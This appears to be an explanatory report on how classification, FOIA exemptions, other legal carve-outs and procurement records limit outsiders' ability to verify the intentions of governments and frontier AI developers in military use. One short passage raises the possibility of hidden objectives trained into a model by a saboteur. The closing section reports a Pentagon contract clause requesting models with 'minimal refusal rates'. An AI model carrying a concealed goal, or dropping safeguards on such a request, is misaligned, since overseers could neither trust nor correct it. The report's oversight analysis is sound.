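# Secrecy in military and intelligence AI programmes and the verification of developers' intentions

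## What is kept secret and what verifying an intention means

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, suggest targets, steer drones and forecast when equipment will need repair. Much of this happens inside classified programmes, government work whose existence, content or results officials may disclose only to people who hold a security clearance and need to know about it. In the United States, such programmes now use versions of the general-purpose models that the public uses. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, make these models. Outsiders have only partial information from which to judge what a government or a company intends to do with them. Verification means systematically gathering evidence that lets one party test another's claim without taking it on trust.

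Even a system's developer may lack evidence of how it was used. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whether the company's model Claude had played a part, he replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, June 2026). The US command running the war was using Claude and other AI tools inside Maven Smart System, which helps to generate "points of interest" for its staff. The command said it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At the time of the interview, the Pentagon was investigating the school strike and had not publicly claimed responsibility for it. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With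 the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* called it an American airstrike.

Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. But he had just said that he did not know what the use was, so his assurance was a belief about a customer's conduct, and he had no records to check it against.

### Who does the work, and how a model reaches a classified network

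The largest US buyer of military AI is the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since a 2025 executive order. Intelligence agencies run their own programmes or share them with the military. Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot for finding people and objects in drone and satellite imagery, and much of its imagery work moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023 (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). Private contractors build much of the software, and the data firm Palantir and the drone maker Anduril are growing fastest. Frontier developers came later, and in July 2025 the department signed contracts for prototypes with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept lists uses for them ranging from "warfighting" to logistics.

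A commercial model usually starts on unclassified systems. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered its employees a special version of Google's Gemini, and later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the department had cleared that version of Gemini for Impact Level 5, which includes sensitive but unclassified material.

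The US Department of Defense uses Impact Levels to grade cloud services by how sensitive the data on them may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's network agency, writes the security guide for these levels and checks each provider against it. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that a provider that passes receives a provisional authorization to host military work. Other military customers can rely on the same authorization, but each must still approve its own system before running it there. Impact Level 6 covers information up to "secret", and Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* adds that providers must keep such data on infrastructure dedicated to classified work. Breaking Defense (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists only Levels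 2, 4, 5 and 6 as having defined security baselines in the guide.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on networks at Levels 6 and 7. The military can also get a model inside another product, as it did with Claude in Maven Smart System. OpenAI's amended contract of February 2026 also lets the company place its engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

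An Impact Level describes the data that a network may carry, not what a model on that network is used for. A model at Level 6 could be summarising fuel deliveries or ranking targets.

### Classification and special access

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the basic US rules for classified information, and the Department of Defense still based its 2024 rules for special access on it. The order defines three levels by the harm that an unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for "confidential", serious damage for "secret" and exceptionally grave damage for "top secret". The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage. To see classified information, a person must have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need that particular information for their work, so two colleagues with identical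 clearances may know nothing of each other's projects.

Some work is placed in a special access programme, which imposes safeguards and limits on access beyond the normal ones for its classification level. Officials may create such a programme only where a statute requires it, or where the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) restricts access to the minimum number of people necessary, including contractors.

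These programmes differ in how much the government admits. The Department of Defense, in *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), distinguishes three kinds:

- An acknowledged programme is one whose existence the government admits while it keeps the details classified.
- An unacknowledged programme is one whose existence officials will not confirm to anyone without access.
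- A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the standard reports to Congress. In each defence and intelligence committee with jurisdiction, only the chair, the senior member of the other party, the staff directors and one security manager may know of it, unless the Secretary or the deputy approves more.

Governments have good reasons for much of this secrecy. Obama's order cites the need to protect citizens, democratic institutions and dealings with other countries. A former official told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, that careless declassification could expose cyber exploits, harm foreign relationships and get people killed. A cyber exploit, a method of breaking into a computer through a flaw, loses its value once the target learns of the flaw and repairs it. Similarly, an enemy who knew which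 AI model sorts a command's drone footage, and what that model tends to miss, could hide vehicles accordingly. Models could also be stolen, and a presidential memo of June 2026 told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. However, only people who already hold the information can use the order's procedure for challenging its classification, and an outsider looking at a blacked-out page cannot tell whether the text was withheld to protect a source or someone's reputation.

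### Four things a programme can hide

Secrecy can cover whether a programme exists, who builds it, what it can do, or what it is for. Officials can release some of these and withhold the others. Obama's order puts "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" in one category of classifiable information and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems in another.

An unacknowledged programme is one whose existence is kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a past example. Secrecy can also be less complete, covering only some of the work under a publicly known contract. As the department's work with the four frontier developers grew, it added projects to their contracts, and the government redacted the descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Readers of those contracts can learn which companies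 are involved and the stated aim of improving "military advantage", but not what the added projects are.

In 2017 the US Department of Defense spoke openly about Project Maven, its aim and roughly what the software would do, but Google's part in building it became public only in March 2018, through the press.

A model's capability can be secret even when the model and its developer are well known. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced AI models perform in cyber operations. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models cross the threshold for special treatment. The public can know that a company has built a model and that the government tests such models for cyber capability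 without knowing how the model performed.

In May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named every company and both kinds of network, but described the purpose only as "lawful operational use". Federal News Network noted in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. The size of the payments might have hinted at the scale of the work, but the department did not immediately answer when Noury, a reporter for *Military Times*, asked about the financial terms.

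Purpose is the item that matters most for judging a developer's aims, and with general-purpose AI the other three do little to narrow it down. An observer who learns that a state has built a ballistic missile submarine can infer a good deal about what it is for, but can infer very little from learning that a state has put a chatbot's underlying model on a secret network.

### Intention, capability and conduct

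An intention is what an organisation aims to do with a system. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do, and from conduct, which is what the organisation has done. People often confuse the three, and the Minab case shows why they should not. Suppose investigators found that Claude had put the school on a list of points of interest. They would learn something about capability and conduct, but several explanations of the intention would remain open: an operator may have trusted old data, a commander may have set a pace that left no time for checks, or someone may have known what the building was and gone ahead. These explanations call for very different judgements of the people involved, even though the strike has the same result in each case.

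Conduct can also come to differ from what anyone intended. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, told a Stanford workshop that officers might use the time AI saves them to make more decisions rather than better ones.

It also matters whose intention is being verified. Within a government, a minister, a field commander and an intelligence analyst may have different aims for the same system, and the company that supplies it has its own. Amodei told Bloomberg that he supported making the US military more effective and that policy had to be left to military decision makers. Yet Anthropic had refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, which led the department to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Even when a company is sincere, a customer can use its tool in ways the company would reject.

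A model has aims only in a weaker sense, as patterns of behaviour that its training has encouraged. These can also differ from what its owners want. A hidden objective is a goal or loyalty that someone has trained into a model without telling those who use or inspect it. Inspectors can learn little from evidence of a company's honesty about whether a saboteur has tampered with its model, or from a clean test of the model about the intentions of the general who gives it orders.

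### Why an intention can only be inferred

Nobody can observe an intention directly. An observer has statements, documents, designs and past conduct, and asks which aim would best account for them. The strength of any piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one aim than under another. In the notation of probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | promise kept) ÷ P(evidence | promise broken)

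An insincere organisation is about as likely as a sincere one to issue a press release promising lawful use. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the press release hardly changes the odds that the organisation is sincere.

Secrecy weakens better evidence in the same way. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is 50 per cent likely to keep to a promised limit, and an inspection would catch a breach 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A developer who keeps the promise always passes and one who breaks it passes one time in five, so a clean result raises the odds that the promise is being kept to five to one, or about 83 per cent. If classified areas are off limits and the inspection would catch only one breach in ten, a clean result raises the probability to only about 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less likely an inspection is to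 catch a breach, the weaker a clean result is as evidence that the developer kept the promise.

A correct judgement about a developer's intentions can become outdated. Until two years ago OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use, and the following year Google dropped its own ban on using its AI for surveillance and weapons, according to The Intercept. An observer who concluded in 2023 that both companies meant to stay out of such work might have been right at the time. If a sincere developer in the example above has a one in five chance of changing its mind each year, the 83 per cent falls to 67 per cent after a year without a new check. Such changes may be slow enough to observe when a weapon takes a decade to build, but a model already running on a classified network can be given a new task in an afternoon.

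In practice, verifying a stated intention means repeatedly testing claims about capability and conduct that must be true if the intention is real.

### Who is allowed to look

How much of this testing is possible depends on who does it. The public has official statements, journalism and any documents released through court cases or records requests. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages about the frontier developers' contracts through a lawsuit, but many were heavily redacted.

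Cleared overseers are the legislators, auditors, inspectors, judges and evaluators whom a government allows to see classified work on behalf of people who may not. They can see far more than the public, but the executive branch controls most of their access. Staff of the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, may enter special access programmes for specific projects, but the personal staff of members of Congress may not. A contractor who wants to give Congress material from such a programme needs the approval of the Pentagon's special access office. Developers' employees are hard to place in this scheme, because an OpenAI engineer posted to a combatant command may see uses of the model that the company's executives never hear about.

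Rival states have no right of access and rely on spies, satellites and the public record, which they read closely. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai uses Pentagon press releases to argue that the US military is moving from separate AI projects to a lasting system that joins frontier models, cloud infrastructure and operational data on classified networks. Obama's order guards against this sort of reading by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

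Rivals can also read anything a government publishes to reassure its citizens. Overseers with security clearances can examine a programme without exposing it, but the public then has to trust their account of what they saw, and a rival government has much less reason to do so.

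## The rules that keep military AI out of the public record

Some rules let officials withhold existing records, while others exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies from producing a public record at all. An outsider can sometimes challenge a refusal to release a record in court, and even a fully redacted page proves that a record exists. If the law never required a public record, the outsider has no grounds to sue for one.

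### What officials may classify

The 2009 executive order on classified information applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. So when a company trains a model with its own money for its own customers, most of what it knows about the model, such as the training data and safety test results, stays outside the classification system. Once the military adopts the model, officials can classify what analysts type into it, which targets it ranks and what faults users find.

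Work done under a government contract falls between the two. Under Obama's order, a contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. People who later summarise or copy classified material carry over the original markings and need no special authority to do so. One official's decision can therefore apply to thousands of files.

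The official must also set a date on which the secrecy ends. If no earlier date suits, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. A chatbot evaluation classified in 2026 on the default terms would stay secret until 2036, by which time the military will almost certainly have replaced the model.

Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document for declassification before that date, but they must describe it well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard for an unacknowledged programme. An agency may also classify an unreleased document after someone has requested it, provided a senior official directs or takes part in the decision and considers each document separately.

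### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that the Act's nine exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 matter most for military AI.

Exemption 1 covers classified records. The statute, as reprinted in the Treasury bureau TTB's *Overview of Exemptions*, requires that the records "are in fact properly classified" under an executive order. A requester can therefore sue and argue, without having seen the document, that officials broke the order's rules, for example by classifying it to avoid embarrassment. Judges may inspect the document in private, though they usually defer to an agency's sworn account of the harm that release would do.

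Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, even if the agency has not classified it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Exemption 3 Statutes* (2017) has at least 35 entries, many of which have little to do with weapons, such as those on tax returns and wiretap records. Section 130 of title 10 of the U.S. Code is relevant to AI because it lets the Secretary of Defense withhold technical data, including software, that has a military or space application and would require a licence to export. Section 424 of the same title protects information about the organisation and staffing of several intelligence agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works on Project Maven.

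A third statute, the U.S. Code's *Research projects* provision, covers "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the normal purchasing rules. The Pentagon used this type of contract for its 2025 agreements with the four frontier developers. Nobody can use FOIA to compel release of a company's proposal for such an agreement, or of business plans and technical information it submitted in confidence, for five years after the department receives them. For the four developers, that protection lasts until about the middle of 2030. A company's proposal explains what it thinks its system could do for the military, so the provision protects some of the best written evidence of the company's initial aims. It does not cover the signed agreements, and journalists have obtained redacted copies of several.

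FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, an agency withholding a company's information usually had to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in a case that began when a newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked how much each shop took in from the food stamp programme. A trial judge had found the predicted harm speculative and ordered the figures released, but the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the assurance can be implied, for instance if the agency has long protected similar records. A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires agencies to foresee some harm to a protected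 interest, but it is now much easier to keep a company's information from being released.

The guidance also limits the exemption. A price the government pays is partly the government's own act, so a supplier will often struggle to claim that it expected the figure to stay private. This helps explain why outsiders can often learn the price of a military AI contract without learning what the government bought. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that supplies generative AI to other parts of the Pentagon. The public purchase record from December 2023 gave the title "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator" but no intended use. Although the work was unclassified, the laboratory sent page after page of fully redacted text when reporters requested the documents, as 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* recounts.

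### Refusing to say whether a record exists

Sometimes even a heading or a page count would reveal a secret. Suppose someone asks an intelligence agency for its records on using a particular model to draft false social media accounts. If the agency replied that it had 300 pages and would release none of them, it would reveal that it had at least considered using the model this way. The 2009 order therefore lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that records exist whenever their existence or nonexistence is itself classified. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine.

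Refusing to comment protects a secret programme only if the agency also refuses when no programme exists. If it denied false rumours and refused to comment only on true ones, every refusal would confirm the rumour. An agency that follows the practice consistently is equally likely to refuse whether or not the programme exists, so by the probability formula given earlier, a refusal should not change an observer's odds. It is therefore a mistake for journalists and campaigners to treat such a refusal as a hint of guilt, or for officials to treat it as reassurance.

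The FOIA section of the U.S. Code also forbids US intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments that request them. This matters little in practice, because a rival government can read whatever the agencies release to an American newspaper.

### When a company does the work

Trade secrecy does not cover military decisions, and the government cannot classify a company's private research just because it would prefer the public not to see it. On a joint project, however, each rule tends to protect information that the other does not. The company can withhold how it trained the model and how often the model fails, while the government can withhold where and why it uses the model. An outsider needs both kinds of information to judge whether a system suits its stated purpose.

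Trade secrecy can also leave the military uninformed about the AI it buys. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology firms, gave its suppliers worksheets on whether their AI met the department's ethical principles, with questions such as how they would prevent someone from manipulating their models. A review the following year found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. According to Toh and Ayoub, the review also found that the department depended on vendors "to self-monitor". Even an inspector with a security clearance could not have found the missing information in the government's files, because the contractors had never provided it.

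State laws on frontier developers also allow some secrecy of this kind. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, but lets them redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". A developer that does so must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and must keep the full text for five years. Outsiders learn more from this than from a Glomar response, because they at least know that something is missing and on what ground. However, the developer, not a classification official, first decides what national security requires.

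Congress can try to get past both kinds of secrecy by questioning the companies directly, but an executive order of November 2026 requires contractors to notify the White House of such requests (National Law Review, *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*, 2026).

### The missing entries in the AI inventories

US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The list covers projects in development, pilots, working systems and retired ones, including AI built by contractors or embedded in larger products. FedScoop counted about 3,600 entries for 2025. None came from the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, because the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies to every agency "except for the Department of Defense and elements of the Intelligence Community".

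Other agencies leave out their national security uses, as Government Executive (2026) confirmed with the budget office. Much of this rests on the legal category of "national security system", which means a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. Payroll and other routine office systems do not normally count, but the Pentagon's exemption from the inventory covers them too because it applies to the whole department. The Pentagon can therefore leave an AI tool that sorts job applications off the public list, even though the Department of Agriculture would have to include the same tool.

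The department keeps its own inventories, but they are secret. Toh and Ayoub cite a report that its unclassified AI spending covered more than 800 projects in 2023, so much of what the public list omits was unclassified. A system's absence from the list does not suggest anything sinister, because the exemption covers harmless office software as well as targeting tools.

### The 2024 memorandum and what replaced it

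For about 20 months the United States had a published set of limits on national security AI. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, and the framework that accompanied it prohibited some uses and required agencies to test and assess "high-impact" ones. The documents came with a classified annex. Each agency had to keep an inventory of its high-impact uses but did not have to show it to Congress or the public. Officials responsible for AI oversight wrote annual reports to the heads of their agencies, which had to publish them only "to the greatest extent practicable". The same officials could waive the safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waivers indefinitely.

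On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance includes the framework and presumably the old annex. The new memorandum ordered another classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy must include reporting requirements, but the memorandum leaves open who will receive the reports. The policy should also match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate".

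The administration argued in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the change was needed because the old document had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, responded in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

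The new memorandum publicly bars agencies from using AI for censorship, to embed ideological bias or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain accountable for compliance. However, the ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The 2024 list had loopholes, but some of its entries were specific enough to check against a leaked document or a court filing. For instance, it barred agencies from using AI to infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason.

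The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year but must report them to two presidential advisers within 30 days. It does not require them to tell Congress or the public, so an outsider could see a company lose its contracts and never learn that a rival with a similar record had received an exception.

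### Military exemptions in other countries' laws

European law keeps military AI out of the public record mainly by exempting it from regulation. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public or private bodies. The Act's technical documentation, risk management and registration requirements for high-risk civilian systems therefore do not apply to them. European armed forces may still keep such records, but the Act gives regulators no right to ask for them.

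The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, the rules still cover a system sold for both civilian and military purposes, and a military system that someone later uses for ordinary policing. The developer of a general-purpose model on sale in Europe therefore produces civilian paperwork even if an army also uses the model. That paperwork describes the commercial product and may reveal little about a version the developer has adapted for a defence ministry alone.

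The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, completely excludes matters of national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they conduct those activities consistently with international law, including human rights law. An intelligence agency thus has an obligation it could in principle break, but the convention does not require its government to report whether it has.

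In the United Kingdom, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not cover the domestic intelligence service MI5, the foreign service MI6 or the signals agency GCHQ. Section 23 also exempts information held by other departments if it came from these agencies or relates to them, and officials do not have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. For other information on national security and defence, covered by sections 24 and 26, officials must consider whether the public interest in release outweighs the public interest in secrecy, a duty that US officials applying Exemption 1 do not have. British departments can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information. A minister can certify that national security requires an exemption, and a requester may challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

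China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and economic development as well as defence and the activities of the armed forces, so an AI project at a university or private firm can qualify as a state secret. The law sets three levels of secrecy, which normally last no more than 30, 20 and 10 years. The 2024 revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but whose release would have some adverse effect. China's rules on open government information apply to administrative agencies but not to the People's Liberation Army.

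The US government releases more about military AI than the Chinese government does, partly because people who request records in the US can sue. The amount each government publishes would therefore be a poor guide to which has more aggressive aims.

### What governments still publish and what they withdraw

The public can learn little from accurate, official figures on US intelligence spending. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the National Security Agency and others, and $30.9 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports operations in the field. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon considered the military programme's total safe to disclose but kept all other figures and programme details classified.

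The trend is slightly more informative. Military intelligence spending rose about 11 per cent from the previous year, and the department has asked for $50 billion for 2027, about 62 per cent more than it received for 2026. Part of that increase may be for AI, or almost none of it, since spending on satellites, staff and a war would produce the same total. The department's open budget is more specific and includes a request for $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026, but Toh and Ayoub point out that this figure covers the drones themselves and omits AI in many other programmes.

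Officials can also stop publishing information that no rule required them to publish. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the Maven Smart System, became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its website had previously named a wider group of officials, but by late November the leadership page listed only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the redesign also removed basic details of the office's priorities and structure.

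Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director appointed that summer had left and that several other senior jobs were empty. The gaps on the page may therefore reflect vacancies or a half-finished redesign as much as a decision to hide names. Either way, outsiders could no longer find out who is responsible for a system that helps plan military operations. In an earlier case that looks more deliberate, the Defense Innovation Unit took its guidelines on responsible AI off its website in 2025. Toh and Ayoub found it unclear whether staff still followed them.

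Withdrawals like these are better evidence than a standing exemption because an observer can compare what officials used to release with what they release now. They are still weak evidence of a bad motive. An office with something to hide would remove its staff list, but so might one that feared foreign hackers would target the people on it.

### Whether the rules hide too much

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that officials who classify too little can expose a capability or a plan to an adversary. Trade secrecy also has a practical defence, because companies would be less willing to give the government their technical data if they expected it to be published.

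Much of the evidence that officials classify too much comes from the government itself. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that "dysfunction" in the department's procedures had led to "incorrect classifications" and was eroding public trust. An official notice in August had described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. The same month, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, reported in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting before the final appeals panel. Over half had reached the panel because an agency missed its deadline to respond.

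These figures mostly measure delay. A page in a backlog may be correctly classified, and neither Feinberg's memo nor the notice, as Lawrence describes them, gives the share of documents that officials had classified wrongly. Both documents also promoted replacing the existing process. The notice asked companies to propose a replacement, and the memo announced a trial of one, an Air Force system that uses AI to help with classification. The figures don't separate AI records from the rest, but they do show that a classified marking is poor evidence that a document is dangerous, and that someone who challenges the marking may wait years for a decision.

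Secrecy is also much easier to justify for some facts than for others. A list of the conditions in which a targeting model fails would help an enemy directly. The name of the official who runs the programme, or a sentence on its purpose, would usually help far less, and outsiders need these facts most to judge intentions. The 2009 order already tells officials to put classified material in a separate addendum, whenever practicable, if it forms only a small part of a document. An agency could use the same method to publish a system's purpose and keep its failure rates secret. It would still have to judge how much a rival could learn by combining that statement with other public information, and outsiders cannot check that judgement without seeing the classified part.

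## What contracts and procurement records reveal

An agency that wants to keep its use of AI secret usually has to pay someone for it, and the payments create records. These include the award announcement, the signed agreement, later modifications that add or drop tasks, and sometimes a database entry listing the sums. Such records are better evidence of intentions than a press release, because the parties may later dispute who owes what, so both have a reason to describe the work exactly.

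How much a document proves depends on its status. A proposal shows what one side wanted, and a signed agreement shows what both sides would accept. Neither shows that anyone did the work, so an observer also needs evidence such as an invoice, a test report or a user's account. Wording matters too, because a company that "will" brief officials is obliged to do so, while one that "can" send them engineers is only permitted to.

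The paperwork that The Intercept obtained on the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI is a good case to practise on. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the FOIA lawsuit, has put the documents online.

### A prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling

The official announcement gave few details about the work. CDAO (2025) named the four companies and said the money would help to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Doug Matty, the office's head at the time, mentioned warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems, which covers most of what a defence ministry does.

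The $200 million attached to each award is a ceiling, the most that the government may pay. The sum the government has actually committed, called the obligation, can be far smaller. The Pentagon's contract notice for OpenAI gave a value of $200 million but an initial obligation of $1,999,998, about 1 per cent of that. The ceiling shows how much room officials left themselves to add work without making a new award. Later obligations would be better evidence of intentions, because an agreement on which the government has spent $150 million matters to someone in a way that a $2 million trial may not.

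All four deals are other transaction agreements, so called because the law lets the Department of Defense enter into transactions "other than" ordinary contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for normal federal purchases, mostly does not apply to them, so the parties can negotiate terms that it would otherwise settle, such as who owns the data that the work produces. This makes it easier for the Pentagon to buy from technology firms that find its usual rules too burdensome, but it also makes the agreements harder to study from outside. Outsiders can guess much of an ordinary contract's content without seeing it, because many of its clauses are standard and public, but they need the document itself to learn the terms of an other transaction agreement.

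The four agreements paid for prototypes, though that term can understate a project's size. If companies competed for a prototype agreement and the winner completes the work, the department can give it a production contract without a second competition. A system can thus go from experiment to wide use without a new call for bids that an outsider might notice. According to The Intercept, the 2025 prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the department now runs on its classified networks.

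These agreements are also harder to find than ordinary contracts. *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, by the journalist Jack Poulson, explains that they do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website, because they fall outside the acquisition rules. Poulson partly blames this for the lack of attention to a deal between OpenAI and Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations on computer networks. Until recently, researchers could look instead in the Federal Procurement Data System, which he calls the main public source on more than $100 billion of military AI contracts, but the Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to it.

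### What the four companies agreed to do

Besides the sale of software, all four agreements include a provision under which the Pentagon and the companies tell each other things they would not tell the public.

The Pentagon could give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how well their models performed and where they expected the technology to go. They would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Some tasks were specific to one company. Google, for instance, was to run seminars on responsible AI use and brief the department on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings.

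Clauses that appear in all four agreements probably came from the department. They are good evidence of what the department wanted, but they reveal less about any one company, except that it was willing to sign. Differences between the agreements are more useful for judging a particular developer, but heavy redaction hides many of them.

The information-sharing provision could also make it harder for a company to claim ignorance later, since a developer that has attended briefings on military missions cannot easily say it thought its model would only write memos. But the provision lists what the companies may receive, and the released pages do not show which briefings took place. Amodei could not have learned even from a full set of briefings whether Claude played a part in the Minab strike, because briefings on plans do not record how soldiers used a model on a given day.

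Under another shared task, the companies would forecast the risks of their own future models so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that this is a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that AI companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Her objection is strong if the department has no other source, because a seller has a reason to dwell on distant dangers and pass over the faults of its current product. The forecasts would still be valuable to outsiders, who could compare what a company tells its military customer with what it tells the public. The release does not show whether the companies have delivered any.

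Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, drew a harsher conclusion from the documents. The agreements mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". She pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI proclaimed firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that included work on autonomous systems, and she said the documents cast doubt on those limits. Under this clause, the companies agreed to more than office work. However, "autonomous systems" also covers supply trucks, mine-clearing robots and software that defends a network, so a company could sign the clause and sincerely refuse to build a weapon that selects its own targets.

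OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 lets the company place engineers with combatant commands to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", which include the commands themselves, the parts of each armed service assigned to them, and headquarters within a theatre of war. By signing this, OpenAI accepted that its employees might work close to military operations. The clause does not show how many have gone, where they went, or what they worked on.

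### The disputed modification P00003

The buying office numbers changes to a US defence agreement P00001, P00002 and so on, so P00003 would be the third modification to OpenAI's agreement. The text the Pentagon released under that number contained the most contested wording in the set, which The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

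The words appear in the list of what OpenAI had to deliver, which included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The text defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request, and developers train their public models to refuse many requests they consider dangerous.

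The order of events matters, because the dispute is over which text the parties signed:

- On 6 February 2026 OpenAI and the government signed a separate document. It indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.
- On 27 February they signed a further version that allowed the use of OpenAI's services on classified networks. It has a section with the same heading on Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.
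- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the papers it received bears a draft marking.
- When The Intercept asked whether the text with the refusal clause was part of the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said that it was the signed version.
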